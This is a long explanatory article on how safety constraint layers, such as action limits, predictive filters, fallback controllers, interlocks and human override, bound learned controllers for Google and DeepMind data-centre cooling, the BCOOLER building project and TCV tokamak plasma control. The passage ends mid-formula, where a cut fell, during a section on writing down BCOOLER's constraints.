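# Safety constraint layers in learned controllers for data centres and tokamaks

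## What do these controllers do, and what is a safety constraint layer?

A safety constraint layer is the set of mechanisms that stop a controller's commands, or the effects of those commands, from passing stated limits. Most industrial plants have something similar. A learned controller is one whose behaviour, or whose model of the plant, comes from data or simulation instead of hand-written rules. Engineers can't predict what a neural network will do by reading its weights, as they can with a hand-written rule, so the layer has to enforce the limits whatever the network outputs.

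Learned controllers have run real facilities since 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had put a learned system in direct control of the cooling in several Google data centres. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that controlled the plasma in a fusion research machine, the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV). DeepMind trained the network with the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne.

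The 2018 announcement is a company blog post without equations, so most of the technical detail on cooling comes from a later project, BCOOLER, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). BCOOLER controlled the cooling of several university buildings and a mixed-use commercial building. Neither site was a data centre, but the paper describes BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one at Google.

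### Setpoints and voltages

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target, issues a correction and starts again. The classic form is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). Write $e(t)$ for the gap between target and measurement at time $t$. The command is then

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The first term reacts to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three gains $K$. PID and its close relatives still handle routine control on most tokamaks, according to *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tests a learned alternative.

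A learned controller can sit above loops like that one, or replace them. In cooling, it sits above them. BCOOLER's output consists largely of setpoints, the target values that lower-level controllers then try to hold. For example, it might send a chiller a setpoint of 44 °F, which the chiller's own loop then works to reach. The rest of the output determines which machines run. If BCOOLER sends nothing for a few minutes, the equipment should still have a target and a working loop. But the chiller will hold a bad setpoint just as steadily as a good one.

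On the TCV tokamak, the learned network replaces the conventional control loops. De Tommasi's *Plasma magnetic control in tokamak devices* describes magnetic control as driving the coil currents, first to create the plasma and then to keep its current, shape and position on target. Conventional designs start from coil currents that engineers compute in advance, then add separate PID loops for vertical position, radial position and plasma current, and usually an outer loop for shape. At TCV, a conventional controller still forms the plasma, and the learned network then takes control at the handover. From then on, the network reads the magnetic sensors and sends a voltage command to each of 19 coils 10,000 times a second, with no lower-level loop to hold the plasma in place.

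### The chiller plant and the tokamak

A chiller plant uses water to move heat out of a building. One loop of chilled water picks up heat indoors and carries it to the chiller, which works like a large refrigerator and moves the heat into a second loop, the condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to cooling towers outside, where evaporation removes the heat. Running a cooling tower harder uses more power but returns colder condenser water, which reduces the chiller's work. In a data centre, the heat comes from the servers, and the plant has to remove it to keep them running, as DeepMind noted in its account of an earlier, advisory system for Google. Hand-written rules, called the sequence of operations (SOO), normally determine which machines run and at what setpoints. The building management system (BMS), the on-site control system, operates the equipment and can accept or reject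 outside commands.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into ions and electrons. Toroidal field coils and the current in the plasma together produce field lines that spiral around the ring. Operators control the plasma by varying the field from the poloidal field coils, as *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) explains for DIII-D, an American tokamak. Physicists like to stretch the plasma vertically because an elongated plasma keeps its heat better, but stretching also makes its vertical position unstable. Without control, any vertical displacement $z_0$ grows exponentially, as $z(t) = z_0\,e^{gt}$, where $g$ is the growth rate. Degrave and colleagues give a growth rate of more than 1.4 kHz for one strongly elongated TCV plasma. At that rate, a displacement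 multiplies by about 2.7 every 0.7 milliseconds, during which the controller can send seven commands.

A controller that reacts too slowly may lose the plasma in a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement. The temperature collapses, heat and particles hit the vessel wall, and the rapid drop in plasma current puts large magnetic forces on the surrounding metal. Damage rises in proportion to the stored energy, according to FusionWiki's *Disruption*, so a small research machine can withstand disruptions that a large one could not. ITER's *Disruption mitigation* warns that disruptions in ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, could cause severe melting inside the vessel and strains that could shorten the machine's life.

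Disruptions are an ordinary hazard under conventional control too, so the baseline rate for judging a learned plasma controller is above zero. On EXL-50U, a compact tokamak that the Chinese company ENN operates, 95 of 251 discharges in one recent series ended in a disruption. Xing and colleagues attribute 77% of those disruptions to loss of vertical position. These figures come from one demanding campaign on one machine. Xing and colleagues also cite a survey of JET, a large European tokamak, where better operating scenarios reduced the disruption rate from about 15% to below 4%.

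### How the controllers learn

Both projects used reinforcement learning. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up on TCV, define its terms in a way that fits cooling as well. At each step $t$ an agent (the controller) receives observations and chooses an action $a_t$. The rule that takes it from one to the other is the policy, $\pi$. The plant moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, and a reward function scores the step with a single number, $r_t$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

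$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\,\big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. BCOOLER's reward is the negative of the energy the plant used in the five-minute step. TCV's reward measures how closely the plasma matches its targets. A value function predicts the total reward that will follow a given action in a given state. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, to find out what they do.

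Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 candidate actions, scores each one with its learned value function, and picks one from the list. It has no network that outputs commands directly. On TCV, the value function is used only during training. A small policy network runs the machine and has 50 microseconds to compute each command. Tracey and colleagues point out that nothing computes the reward during deployment, so a limit that enters through the reward affects the running system only through the network's weights.

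The training data differ just as much. TCV's network learned in FGE, a simulator of the plasma and the coils, with 5,000 copies running in parallel, generally for one to three days. Losing a simulated plasma does no damage, so the agent can explore freely. But it learns the simulator's physics, and Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that FGE represents some regimes poorly, so they steered the training away from them.

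BCOOLER's designers had no faithful simulator, so they trained it on the plant's own logs and retrained it every day. A month of logs gives about 10,000 examples, which is as many steps as TCV's controller takes in one second of plasma. The logs also had little variety in their actions, because the SOO is deterministic and kept many settings the same throughout. As a result, the early models learned to ignore the actions and predict from the plant's state alone. To get better data, BCOOLER had to explore on the live plant, in about 5% of its decisions, while people were in the buildings.

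### Limits on commands and limits on the plant

Luo and colleagues write BCOOLER's task as reward maximisation under two sets of constraints:

$$x \le a_t \le y \;\;\text{for all } t, \qquad\qquad c(s_t, \dots, s_{T_c}) \le u.$$

The inequality on the left is an action constraint. It depends only on the command, so software can check it before the controller sends the command. In the paper's example, the temperature setpoint of one chiller is capped at 42 °F. The inequality on the right is an observation constraint, which limits what the plant does later. Here $c$ is a function of future readings, such as one sensor's highest reading up to a horizon $T_c$. In the paper's example, a certain temperature sensor must never read above 45 °F over that horizon.

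A controller has to predict future observations to avoid violating a constraint on them. For the advisory system, DeepMind had already trained separate networks to forecast the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour. Such forecasts can fail because the weather changes and some actions have long-lasting effects.

Limiting a controller's commands does not guarantee that the results stay within limits. At times during the BCOOLER trials, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced water at 43 °F. If the chiller's sensor had read too low instead, an allowed setpoint would have produced water that was too warm.

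The plasma controller for EXL-50U has both an action constraint and an observation constraint. Its policy outputs a number between −1 and 1, which a fixed formula scales to between −180 and +180 volts. This is an action constraint, because the network cannot command a larger voltage. The observation constraint is on the plasma's height. In training, a simulated run stops as soon as the plasma strays 5 cm from the midplane. Capping the voltage does not guarantee that the plasma stays within 5 cm. A cap that is too tight could make the plasma more likely to stray, because the controller could not push it back hard enough.

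BCOOLER had to respect 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Its designers required it to always meet the action constraints but tolerated small violations of the observation constraints. This division is sensible because only the action constraints can be guaranteed. However, the damage in data centres and tokamaks comes from conditions such as hot water and a drifting plasma, which fall under observation constraints.

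### Four places to enforce a limit

Designers can enforce a limit during training, when the controller chooses an action, through a separate check between the controller and the plant, or through the plant's own protection systems.

During training, designers can lower the reward near a limit, or set a termination condition, which ends the simulated run with a penalty if it crosses the limit. The designers of the TCV controller set termination conditions for maximum coil current, among other things. Both methods can use quantities that no sensor measures, because the simulator exposes every quantity in the model. On the real machine, however, the limit exists only as the network's learned tendency to stay within it.

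Constraints can be enforced during operation, each time the controller chooses an action. BCOOLER discards candidate actions that break an action constraint, then those whose predicted consequences break an observation constraint, and chooses among the rest. EXL-50U's voltage formula also enforces constraints at this stage. The weakness of observation constraints is that the same learned system predicts both an action's benefits and its safety, so an error in one prediction may well be an error in the other.

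A separate check avoids that dependence if its rules come from elsewhere. In Google's data centres, the local control system tests each instruction from the cloud against its own constraints. This test is one of eight safeguards that Gamble and Gao list. The BMS in BCOOLER's buildings runs its own safety checks and can alter a command before passing it on. A check can also transfer control from the learned system to a fallback controller, a simpler one that the operators trust. In cooling, the fallback is the SOO. Engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for the general scheme, in which a monitor switches to the fallback before the plant crosses a limit.

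The plant's own protection acts last and does not depend on which controller is running. An interlock blocks or shuts down equipment when a measurement crosses a limit. *Recent progress of JT-60SA project toward plasma operation* reports that the coil protection strategy for JT-60SA, a large tokamak in Japan, includes cutting power to the coils immediately if the vacuum deteriorates. Such an interlock sacrifices the experiment to protect the machine, whereas a fallback controller tries to save both. Degrave and colleagues do not guarantee that their controllers avoid disruptions, and they advise a fallback controller or an interlock for any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption.

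The main cases compare as follows, with BCOOLER supplying the number of cooling commands.

| | Google and DeepMind's cooling work | TCV plasma control |
|---|---|---|
| Decision interval | 5 minutes | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Commands per decision | 12 setpoints and equipment choices | 19 coil voltages |
| Source of training data | Logs from the plant's own sensors | FGE simulator |
| Fallback | The site's hand-written rules, which operators can restore at any time | Conventional controller before the handover; Degrave and colleagues advise a fallback or interlock for less tolerant machines |
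| Harm if control is lost | Overheated servers, or uncomfortable buildings, over minutes or longer | Disruption, with heat and force on the vessel, within milliseconds |

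## What did Google hand over to its cooling controller, and with what safeguards?

In 2016, Google's first learned cooling system used DeepMind's neural networks to recommend settings, which data-centre operators vetted before carrying them out. The 2018 system sent its settings straight to the plant. Direct control removed the built-in safeguard of human review, so Google had to replace it.

### From advice to direct control

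The advisory system's networks learned from past records of temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. One group predicted the site's future power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers. The system then simulated the recommended actions, using its forecasts of temperature and pressure, to check that they would stay within operating limits. So Google already had a predictive filter in 2016, with an operator as a further check.

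Gamble and Gao write that the operators pushed for more automation. The operators had learned from the recommendations, for example, that spreading the cooling load across more machines can help. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. The 2018 controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, too many for operators to sensibly vet by hand.

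Google let the controller choose the cooling settings and apply them. The operators kept control of the limits and could take back the plant at any time. Gamble and Gao do not list the settings that the controller could change. It could probably change fewer than BCOOLER, because Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER, unlike Google's system, controlled several chillers, which added many possible actions and constraints.

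### One five-minute cycle

In each cycle, a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors goes to Google's cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software looks for the combination that satisfies the safety constraints with the lowest predicted energy use, and sends it to the data centre. The local control system checks the instructions against its own constraints and then implements them.

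Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards around this cycle. Three apply between the prediction and the plant: uncertainty estimation, two-layer verification and constant communication.

Uncertainty estimation addresses a weakness of any model fitted to past data. If the software asks a neural network about settings unlike any in its records, the network still returns a number, and the number may be badly wrong. Searching for the lowest number makes this worse. Suppose the network predicts $E(a) + \varepsilon(a)$ for action $a$, where $E$ is the true energy use and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The search picks

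$$a^* = \arg\min_a \big[E(a) + \varepsilon(a)\big],$$

which favours actions whose energy use the network has underestimated. With billions of potential actions, as Gamble and Gao put it, some of those errors will be large. Google's system therefore calculates its confidence in each action and eliminates the doubtful ones. Gamble and Gao do not explain how it calculates confidence, where the cut-off lies or what happens if no action passes. BCOOLER trains several networks and measures how far their predictions disagree. That method can miss an error that all the networks share, such as one from a faulty sensor.

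Two-layer verification catches commands that are plainly out of bounds, whether from a software fault in the cloud or a message damaged in transit. The first layer, in the cloud, checks the chosen actions against a list of constraints that the operators defined. The local control system then runs its own check. The value of this second layer depends on how much the two sets of constraints differ. If the same people wrote both, a limit they forgot is likely to be missing from both.

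The local check may cover only action constraints, since Gamble and Gao don't mention a forecasting model at the site. They also don't say what the local system does after it rejects a command. It might keep the previous settings, change the command to the nearest allowed value, or end AI control.

The learned system runs in the cloud and the cooling equipment does not, so the link between them can fail. Constant communication is the safeguard against this, though Gamble and Gao name it without describing it. Engineers usually build a heartbeat, a signal that each side expects at fixed intervals and whose absence triggers a response. If Google did the same, the important setting is how long the plant waits without a signal before it stops relying on the cloud. The longer it waits, the more likely the weather or the server load has changed since the last setpoints arrived.

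### Returning control to the site

The other five safeguards deal with a controller that is already running the plant badly. Continuous monitoring is meant to catch violations of the safety constraints. Presumably it compares sensor readings with limits, so it would detect when an allowed command has a bad effect because a forecast was wrong or a pump failed. Gamble and Gao do not say which readings it uses, how often it checks them or where it runs. The location matters because a monitor in the cloud would stop working whenever the link failed.

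If the AI system violates a constraint, automatic failover puts it into a "neutral state". Taken literally, this means the failover happens after the violation, whereas runtime assurance switches controllers before the plant crosses a limit. The difference may be small in practice, since operators can set a constraint well below the temperature that would harm a server. Whether a backup can still act in time depends on these margins, which Google has not published. Gamble and Gao also do not define the neutral state, which could be the ordinary site rules or a set of safe holding values.

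A failover can itself cause trouble, because the learned controller and the hand-written rules may call for different numbers of machines, and an abrupt switch could start and stop several at once. Google uses smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. But a gradual change takes time, and a plant that has just crossed a temperature limit may need a quick one. Gamble and Gao give no transfer time and do not say whether urgent transfers are faster.

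When operators need to leave AI control, the plant falls back on on-site rules and heuristics. These don't need the cloud or a neural network, and plants have run on similar rules for years. But that experience comes mostly from conditions the rules themselves produced. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-centre operator, said it was "amazing" to see the AI use winter weather to make colder water than normal. After a failover from such a state, the rules would take over in conditions where they have seldom been used. This case is probably benign, because colder water leaves more margin before the servers overheat, but Gamble and Gao report no tests of failovers from unusual states.

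Gamble and Gao stress human override more than any other safeguard. Operators can leave AI control whenever they choose, and their commands supersede the AI's. An operator can respond to a fault that no rule covers, but only if they notice it. Google automated the work partly because supervision took too much effort, and the override depends on how well operators still supervise the system. Gamble and Gao do not report how many operators watch the system or how often they have stepped in.

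The eight safeguards are not all independent. If monitoring misses a fault, failover, smooth transfer and the backup rules do not start unless an operator intervenes. Gamble and Gao also give no thresholds or number of failovers, and they name no one who tested the safeguards. The statement that the system operates "safely and dependably" is Google's own. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), a second version published on Google's blog, has nearly the same text and adds no independent evidence.

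### A narrower operating range

Google took one more precaution, which is not on the list of eight. It deliberately confined the controller to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings in return. Let $A$ be the full set of actions that the plant could safely take, and $A'$ a smaller set inside it. Then

$$\min_{a \in A'} E(a) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in A} E(a),$$

so the best action in the narrow range can never use less energy than the best action overall.

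A fixed range does not depend on a forecast. A wrong prediction can still lead the controller to the worst setting in the range, but that setting will be closer to normal operation than the worst setting in a wider range. The networks should also predict better within a narrow range, because more of their data comes from similar conditions. Luo and colleagues note that a data centre's cooling demand tends to be fairly stable, which suits this kind of limit. The narrow range may well have improved safety more than some of the eight named mechanisms did, but nobody outside Google can check because Google did not publish the range's width.

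Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured, to save more energy. They specified no test that the system would have to pass first.

### The 40% and 30% figures

Google's two headline figures come from different systems and different measures, and both are the company's own.

The 40% figure is the advisory system's reduction in cooling energy. DeepMind describes it once as "up to 40 percent" and once as a reduction the system achieved consistently. The published chart covers a typical day of testing at a live data centre. PUE drops when the recommendations are switched on and rises when they are switched off. Comparing the same site within a day rules out many other explanations, but one day can't show how the system performs across the seasons.

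DeepMind also reports a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. If nothing else changed, cooling must have made up $0.15/0.40 = 37.5\%$ of the overhead. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported this as a 15% improvement in PUE itself, which is a much larger claim. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, for example, that would bring PUE down to 0.95, which is impossible because a building's total energy use includes that of its computers. Cutting the overhead by 15% would lower the site's PUE to about 1.10.

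For direct control, Gamble and Gao report a 12% improvement at launch, rising to about 30% over nine months, compared with performance before AI control. They measure this in kW of power used per ton of cooling, where a ton is roughly 3.5 kW of heat removal. The measure adjusts for how much heat the plant removed but not for the weather.

Subtracting 30 from 40 doesn't show how much was lost by narrowing the range, because the two figures differ in measure, baseline and period.

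Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12% to 30% to additional data. Their graph shows training examples increasing from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million, though they do not define an example. A single plant producing one example every five minutes would need about 760 years to produce 80 million.

Part of the rise may have other causes. The graph plots trailing twelve-month performance over a period of less than a year. If the averaging window reached back before the launch, the line would climb simply because months under AI control were replacing earlier ones. The weather also changed during this period. BCOOLER's savings grew over time too, and Luo and colleagues suggested that this might be due to a better model from more data, software fixes, or weather that left more room for savings.

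### Is it reinforcement learning?

The press immediately called the 2018 system reinforcement learning. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* said it worked by trial and error. Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". They describe networks that predict the effects of actions, followed by a search for the best safe action. That description also fits predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the plant to compare possible actions at every step.

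Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. Their description is better evidence because they worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. Rawat (2026) counts BCOOLER as a field deployment of reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, but excludes Google's data centres unless a public primary source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control.

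Rawat's standard is reasonable for a list of confirmed cases, since "similar" doesn't specify which parts the two algorithms shared. Still, DeepMind staff were well placed to compare them. Like BCOOLER, Google's system most likely learned from logs how to score actions, chose among the best-scoring ones and retrained on the results. That would make it reinforcement learning, though not the unrestricted trial and error that ITPro's description suggests.

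Whether the system explored on the live plant, as BCOOLER did, matters more for safety than its label. Gamble and Gao describe only the removal of low-confidence actions, which is the opposite of exploration. If Google's controller did explore, they don't say what limits were placed on it.

There is little evidence about how Google uses the system today. In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine described it in the present tense and wrote that deployment across Google's global fleet began in 2016. DeepMind's own account from 2016 describes a test at a live data centre and a plan to roll the system out more broadly. Two years later, Gamble and Gao said only that "multiple" data centres were under direct control. Because the magazine is imprecise about this history, it is weak evidence of what Google runs now. More generally, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026),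 a survey, finds that deployment evidence for learned cooling control has not kept pace with the algorithms.

### Google's published controller for server-floor air

Google researchers did publish the equations of a different cooling controller, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018). It ran the air handling units on a server floor. Lazic, Lu and colleagues contrast this with DeepMind's earlier work, which adjusted the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers and the setpoints for injecting chilled water. Air handling units draw in hot air from the servers, cool it over cold water and blow it into the aisles in front of the racks. Each unit has a fan and a water valve, which a local PID controller normally operates.

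The learned controller replaced those PID loops with a linear model of the whole floor:

$$x[t] = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x[t-k] + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u[t-k] + C\,d[t-1].$$

Here $x$ contains the temperatures and air pressures, $u$ the fan speeds and valve openings, and $d$ the factors the controller cannot change, such as server power and the temperature of the incoming water. Each step lasts 30 seconds, and the matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$ are learned. To guard against failed sensors, the team used the median reading from each local group.

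Lazic and colleagues call this both model-predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning, so the two categories in Rawat's test can overlap.

The model started with no knowledge of the plant and learned from three hours of random exploration on the live server floor. Every fan and valve followed the rule

$$u[t+1] = \max\big(u_{\min},\, \min(u_{\max},\, u[t] + v)\big), \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta).$$

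At each step, the control moves by a random amount of at most $\Delta$ and stops at the ends of its allowed range. The team based the range on historical data. They capped the step size because large changes can wear out the hardware. The cap also limits how quickly conditions can worsen, since a fan or valve can move by at most $10\Delta$ in five minutes.

Exploration gave the team a better model than ordinary logs did. For comparison, the team trained a second model on a week of logs from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data as exploration had supplied. Those controllers had kept the floor so steady that the logs showed little about the effects of other settings. When each model ran the floor for about a day, the average control cost was 110.2 for the model trained on exploration and 117.9 for the one trained on logs. A third model, trained on three hours of data in which the controller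 always chose the action that looked best at the time, had an average control cost of 140.4. These averages cover only the periods when temperature and pressure were near their targets.

After exploration, the controller planned a sequence of actions every 30 seconds, executed the first one and then planned again. It set each control as

$$u[\tau] = \max\big(u_{\min},\, \min(u_{\max},\, u[\tau-1] + \Delta\tanh(z))\big),$$

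where $z$ is the number that the optimiser adjusts. Because $\tanh(z)$ always lies between −1 and 1, no value of $z$ can break the limits on range or step size. Temperature has no such guarantee. It enters the calculation through a penalty of the form $q\,(x - x_{\text{target}})^2$, which the optimiser weighs against the cost of running fans and using water. A floor that is too warm raises the total cost, but the formula does not forbid it.

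With the same targets, the learned controller cost 94% as much to run as the PID controllers, and 90.7% as much when it regulated cold-aisle temperature directly. The PID controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the server load was low. The 94% figure comes from comparing one day of learned control with a week of PID control, using only the roughly 74% of the data in which conditions were close to their targets, so it is little guide to cost when the floor had drifted off target. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise estimate would need longer experiments.

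Later writers have sometimes misreported these results. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits the controller with a 17.9% cost reduction. That is the fall in the optimiser's internal cost, from 142.2 to 116.7, and the corresponding saving in dollars was 6%. The same paper says Lazic and colleagues criticised DeepMind's 40% claim, but they cite DeepMind's work as a successful demonstration.

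NIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018). One reviewer asked for a comparison with DeepMind's system, or a reason why none was possible, but the final paper has no such comparison. Another asked whether the team limited only the size of the control steps during exploration or also monitored temperatures at critical points. The paper describes the limits on range and step size but gives no temperature at which exploration would have stopped.

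## How does a cooling controller filter out unsafe actions?

Google's server-floor controller could allow a warmer aisle in return for a lower cost. BCOOLER instead discards any action that it predicts will break a limit, then compares the energy use of the remaining actions. Luo and colleagues tested it at a university and in a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

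### Listing the permitted actions

A BCOOLER action is a list of 12 numbers. At one site, these numbers included a temperature setpoint for each of three chillers, between 40 and 52 °F, the condenser water flow, and the numbers of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run. Even if each continuous setting could take only four values, there would be about 10 million combinations.

BCOOLER has about a minute to choose an action after receiving new sensor readings, which is too little time to score every possible action. It therefore builds each action one setting at a time and drops a combination as soon as it breaks one of the 59 action constraints. Suppose a constraint requires at least as many condenser pumps as chillers. BCOOLER drops any combination with three chillers and two pumps without filling in the other settings. About 100,000 complete actions usually remain. If more remain, BCOOLER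 keeps each one with probability $100{,}000/N$, where $N$ is the number remaining.

Most of BCOOLER's candidate actions are small changes to the current settings, and a few are larger. For each continuous setting, it samples the size of the change from a log-uniform distribution, in which a change of 0.5 to 1 degree is as likely as one of 2 to 4 degrees. The largest allowed change also limits how far the settings can move in five minutes.

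BCOOLER filters out unsafe actions before any neural network makes a prediction, so it would not send a forbidden command even if every prediction were wrong. This guarantee depends only on the constraints being correct and the checking code having no bugs.

### Predicting the consequences

Ten neural networks then score every candidate action. Each network's 62 inputs are the 12 numbers in the action and 50 sensor readings that the team selected from 176. One of its 25 outputs predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. Each of the other 24 corresponds to an observation constraint and predicts the highest or lowest value a particular sensor will reach in that time. Checking an upper limit requires the highest value, because a temperature that averages 44 °F could still peak at 46 °F.

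Training is ordinary regression. For each moment sampled from the logs, the software compares the network's prediction with what happened over the next 15 minutes and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. Many reinforcement-learning methods instead train a network partly on its own later predictions, which lets them estimate effects far into the future. Luo and colleagues decided against this partly because it works poorly for maximum and minimum values. They also found that facility managers understood a fixed horizon more easily than a discount factor.

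The ten networks have the same structure and training data but start from different random weights and process the data in different orders. Their predictions tend to be close together for situations that are common in the logs and further apart for unfamiliar ones. BCOOLER uses the mean of the ten predictions, $\mu$, as its estimate and their standard deviation, $\sigma$, as a measure of uncertainty.

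### Rejecting and choosing

For a measurement with an upper limit $u$, a candidate $a$ in plant state $s$ passes only if

$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u.$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 1, so the prediction must satisfy the limit with a margin of at least one standard deviation. The table applies the rule to three invented candidates, with a 45 °F limit on the water supplied to the building.

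| Candidate | Mean prediction | Standard deviation | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 °F | 0.3 °F | 44.5 °F | Passes |
| B | 43.5 °F | 1.0 °F | 44.5 °F | Passes |
| C | 44.6 °F | 0.6 °F | 45.2 °F | Fails |

All three mean predictions are below 45 °F, but BCOOLER rejects C because the networks' predictions for it vary too much for a mean so close to the limit.

One standard deviation is a modest margin. If the true temperature followed a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation in the table, it would exceed 45 °F about 0.4% of the time under A and about 7% under B. Under a candidate that barely passed, it would exceed the limit about 16% of the time. The real risk could be higher, because $\sigma$ leaves out sudden changes in the weather and any error that all ten networks share.

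BCOOLER's search for low energy use also often leads it to actions near the upper temperature limit, because chillers generally use less power when they can supply warmer water. Luo and colleagues describe times when BCOOLER was pushing the supply temperature towards its 45 °F limit. With so many candidates, some near the limit will pass only because the networks have underestimated the temperature.

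BCOOLER normally picks the remaining candidate with the lowest pessimistic energy estimate, $\mu_E + \sigma_E$. If the networks predict $500 \pm 10$ kW for one action and $480 \pm 40$ kW for another, the pessimistic estimates are 510 and 520 kW, so BCOOLER picks the first action even though the second has the lower mean.

In the 5% of decisions when it explores, about 14 a day, BCOOLER uses the optimistic estimate, $\mu_E - \sigma_E$. The two actions then score 490 and 440 kW, which favours the second. BCOOLER draws an action at random, with better scores more likely:

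$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,\text{score}_j}}, \qquad \text{score}_i = -\mu_E(s,a_i) + \sigma_E(s,a_i).$$

The parameter $\beta$, which the team set to 0.01, controls how strongly the draw favours good scores. Exploratory actions must pass the same constraint filter as any other. However, exploration favours actions whose energy use is uncertain, and the networks may well have seen too few similar actions to predict their effect on temperature either.

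### The limits of the filter

The filter guarantees that the observation constraints are met only if its predictions are correct, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. It also checks only the next 15 minutes, so an action that passes at 10:00 can still leave the plant unable to avoid a violation at 10:30.

A filter has an advantage over the usual alternative, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an action breaks a limit. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 104 papers on field trials of advanced building control, found that reinforcement-learning projects typically handle limits this way. Someone then has to decide how large the penalty for each violation should be, and Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific values from the people running the buildings.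 BCOOLER's filter rejects any action that fails its checks, however much energy the action would save.

The filter uses the same networks and data as the energy predictions, so it is not an independent check on them. The team divided each network into "towers", groups of outputs with their own selection of inputs. This gives some separation, because an energy prediction and a temperature prediction may use different sensors, but gaps in the logs still affect both.

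A physical model could provide a more independent check. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) describe one in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*. It calculates temperatures and power from equations for heat and fluid flow, with coefficients fitted to plant data. They built it for training controllers and research, not for checking live commands. It takes about 10 seconds to simulate each five-minute step, so simulating 15 minutes for each of 100,000 candidate actions, one after another, would take about 35 days.

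Simulating only the chosen action would take 30 seconds, which is within the minute BCOOLER has. However, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that the same simulator takes 20 to 40 seconds per step, which would be too slow. Chervonyi and colleagues also say the simulator's accuracy needs more testing.

### Switching BCOOLER on and off

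By default, the plant's hand-written rules, called the sequence of operations (SOO), control the equipment. BCOOLER's recommendations take effect only after an operator flips a switch in the building management system (BMS) to accept them. Even then, the BMS can alter an action after running its own safety checks.

Luo and colleagues treat the building management system (BMS) as part of the plant's behaviour, so BCOOLER's networks learn what follows a recommendation after the BMS has altered it. If engineers change how the BMS handles recommendations, some of the learned predictions become out of date. During the live experiment, engineers made several changes to the software that turns BCOOLER's actions into raw equipment commands.

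Control returns to the SOO automatically if BCOOLER violates a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produces no action, either because of a bug or because every candidate has failed. The first trigger acts only after the violation, which is reasonable in a building where slightly warm water for a few minutes does little harm.

The BCOOLER team or Trane, which provided the BMS, could also switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to switch AI control back on by hand. The same probably applied after an automatic shutdown, since Luo and colleagues describe no other way to start AI control. Manual restarting stops a faulty controller from repeatedly taking and losing control. It also gives engineers a chance to find the fault before restarting it. The team discovered some data problems only after BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

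### Writing down the limits

The filter enforces only the limits that someone has written down. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager can easily recognise a violation in a particular situation but has great difficulty listing every possible violation in advance. The managers had never needed to state their limits mathematically. The BCOOLER team, Trane and the managers drew up the list of constraints specifically for the project.

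Some of the constraints were complicated. One limited a temperature $t_1$ as follows:

$$t_1 \le \min\!\Big(h_3,\; 3 + \max\!\Big(h_1,\; \min\!\Big(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\Big)\Big)\Big).$$

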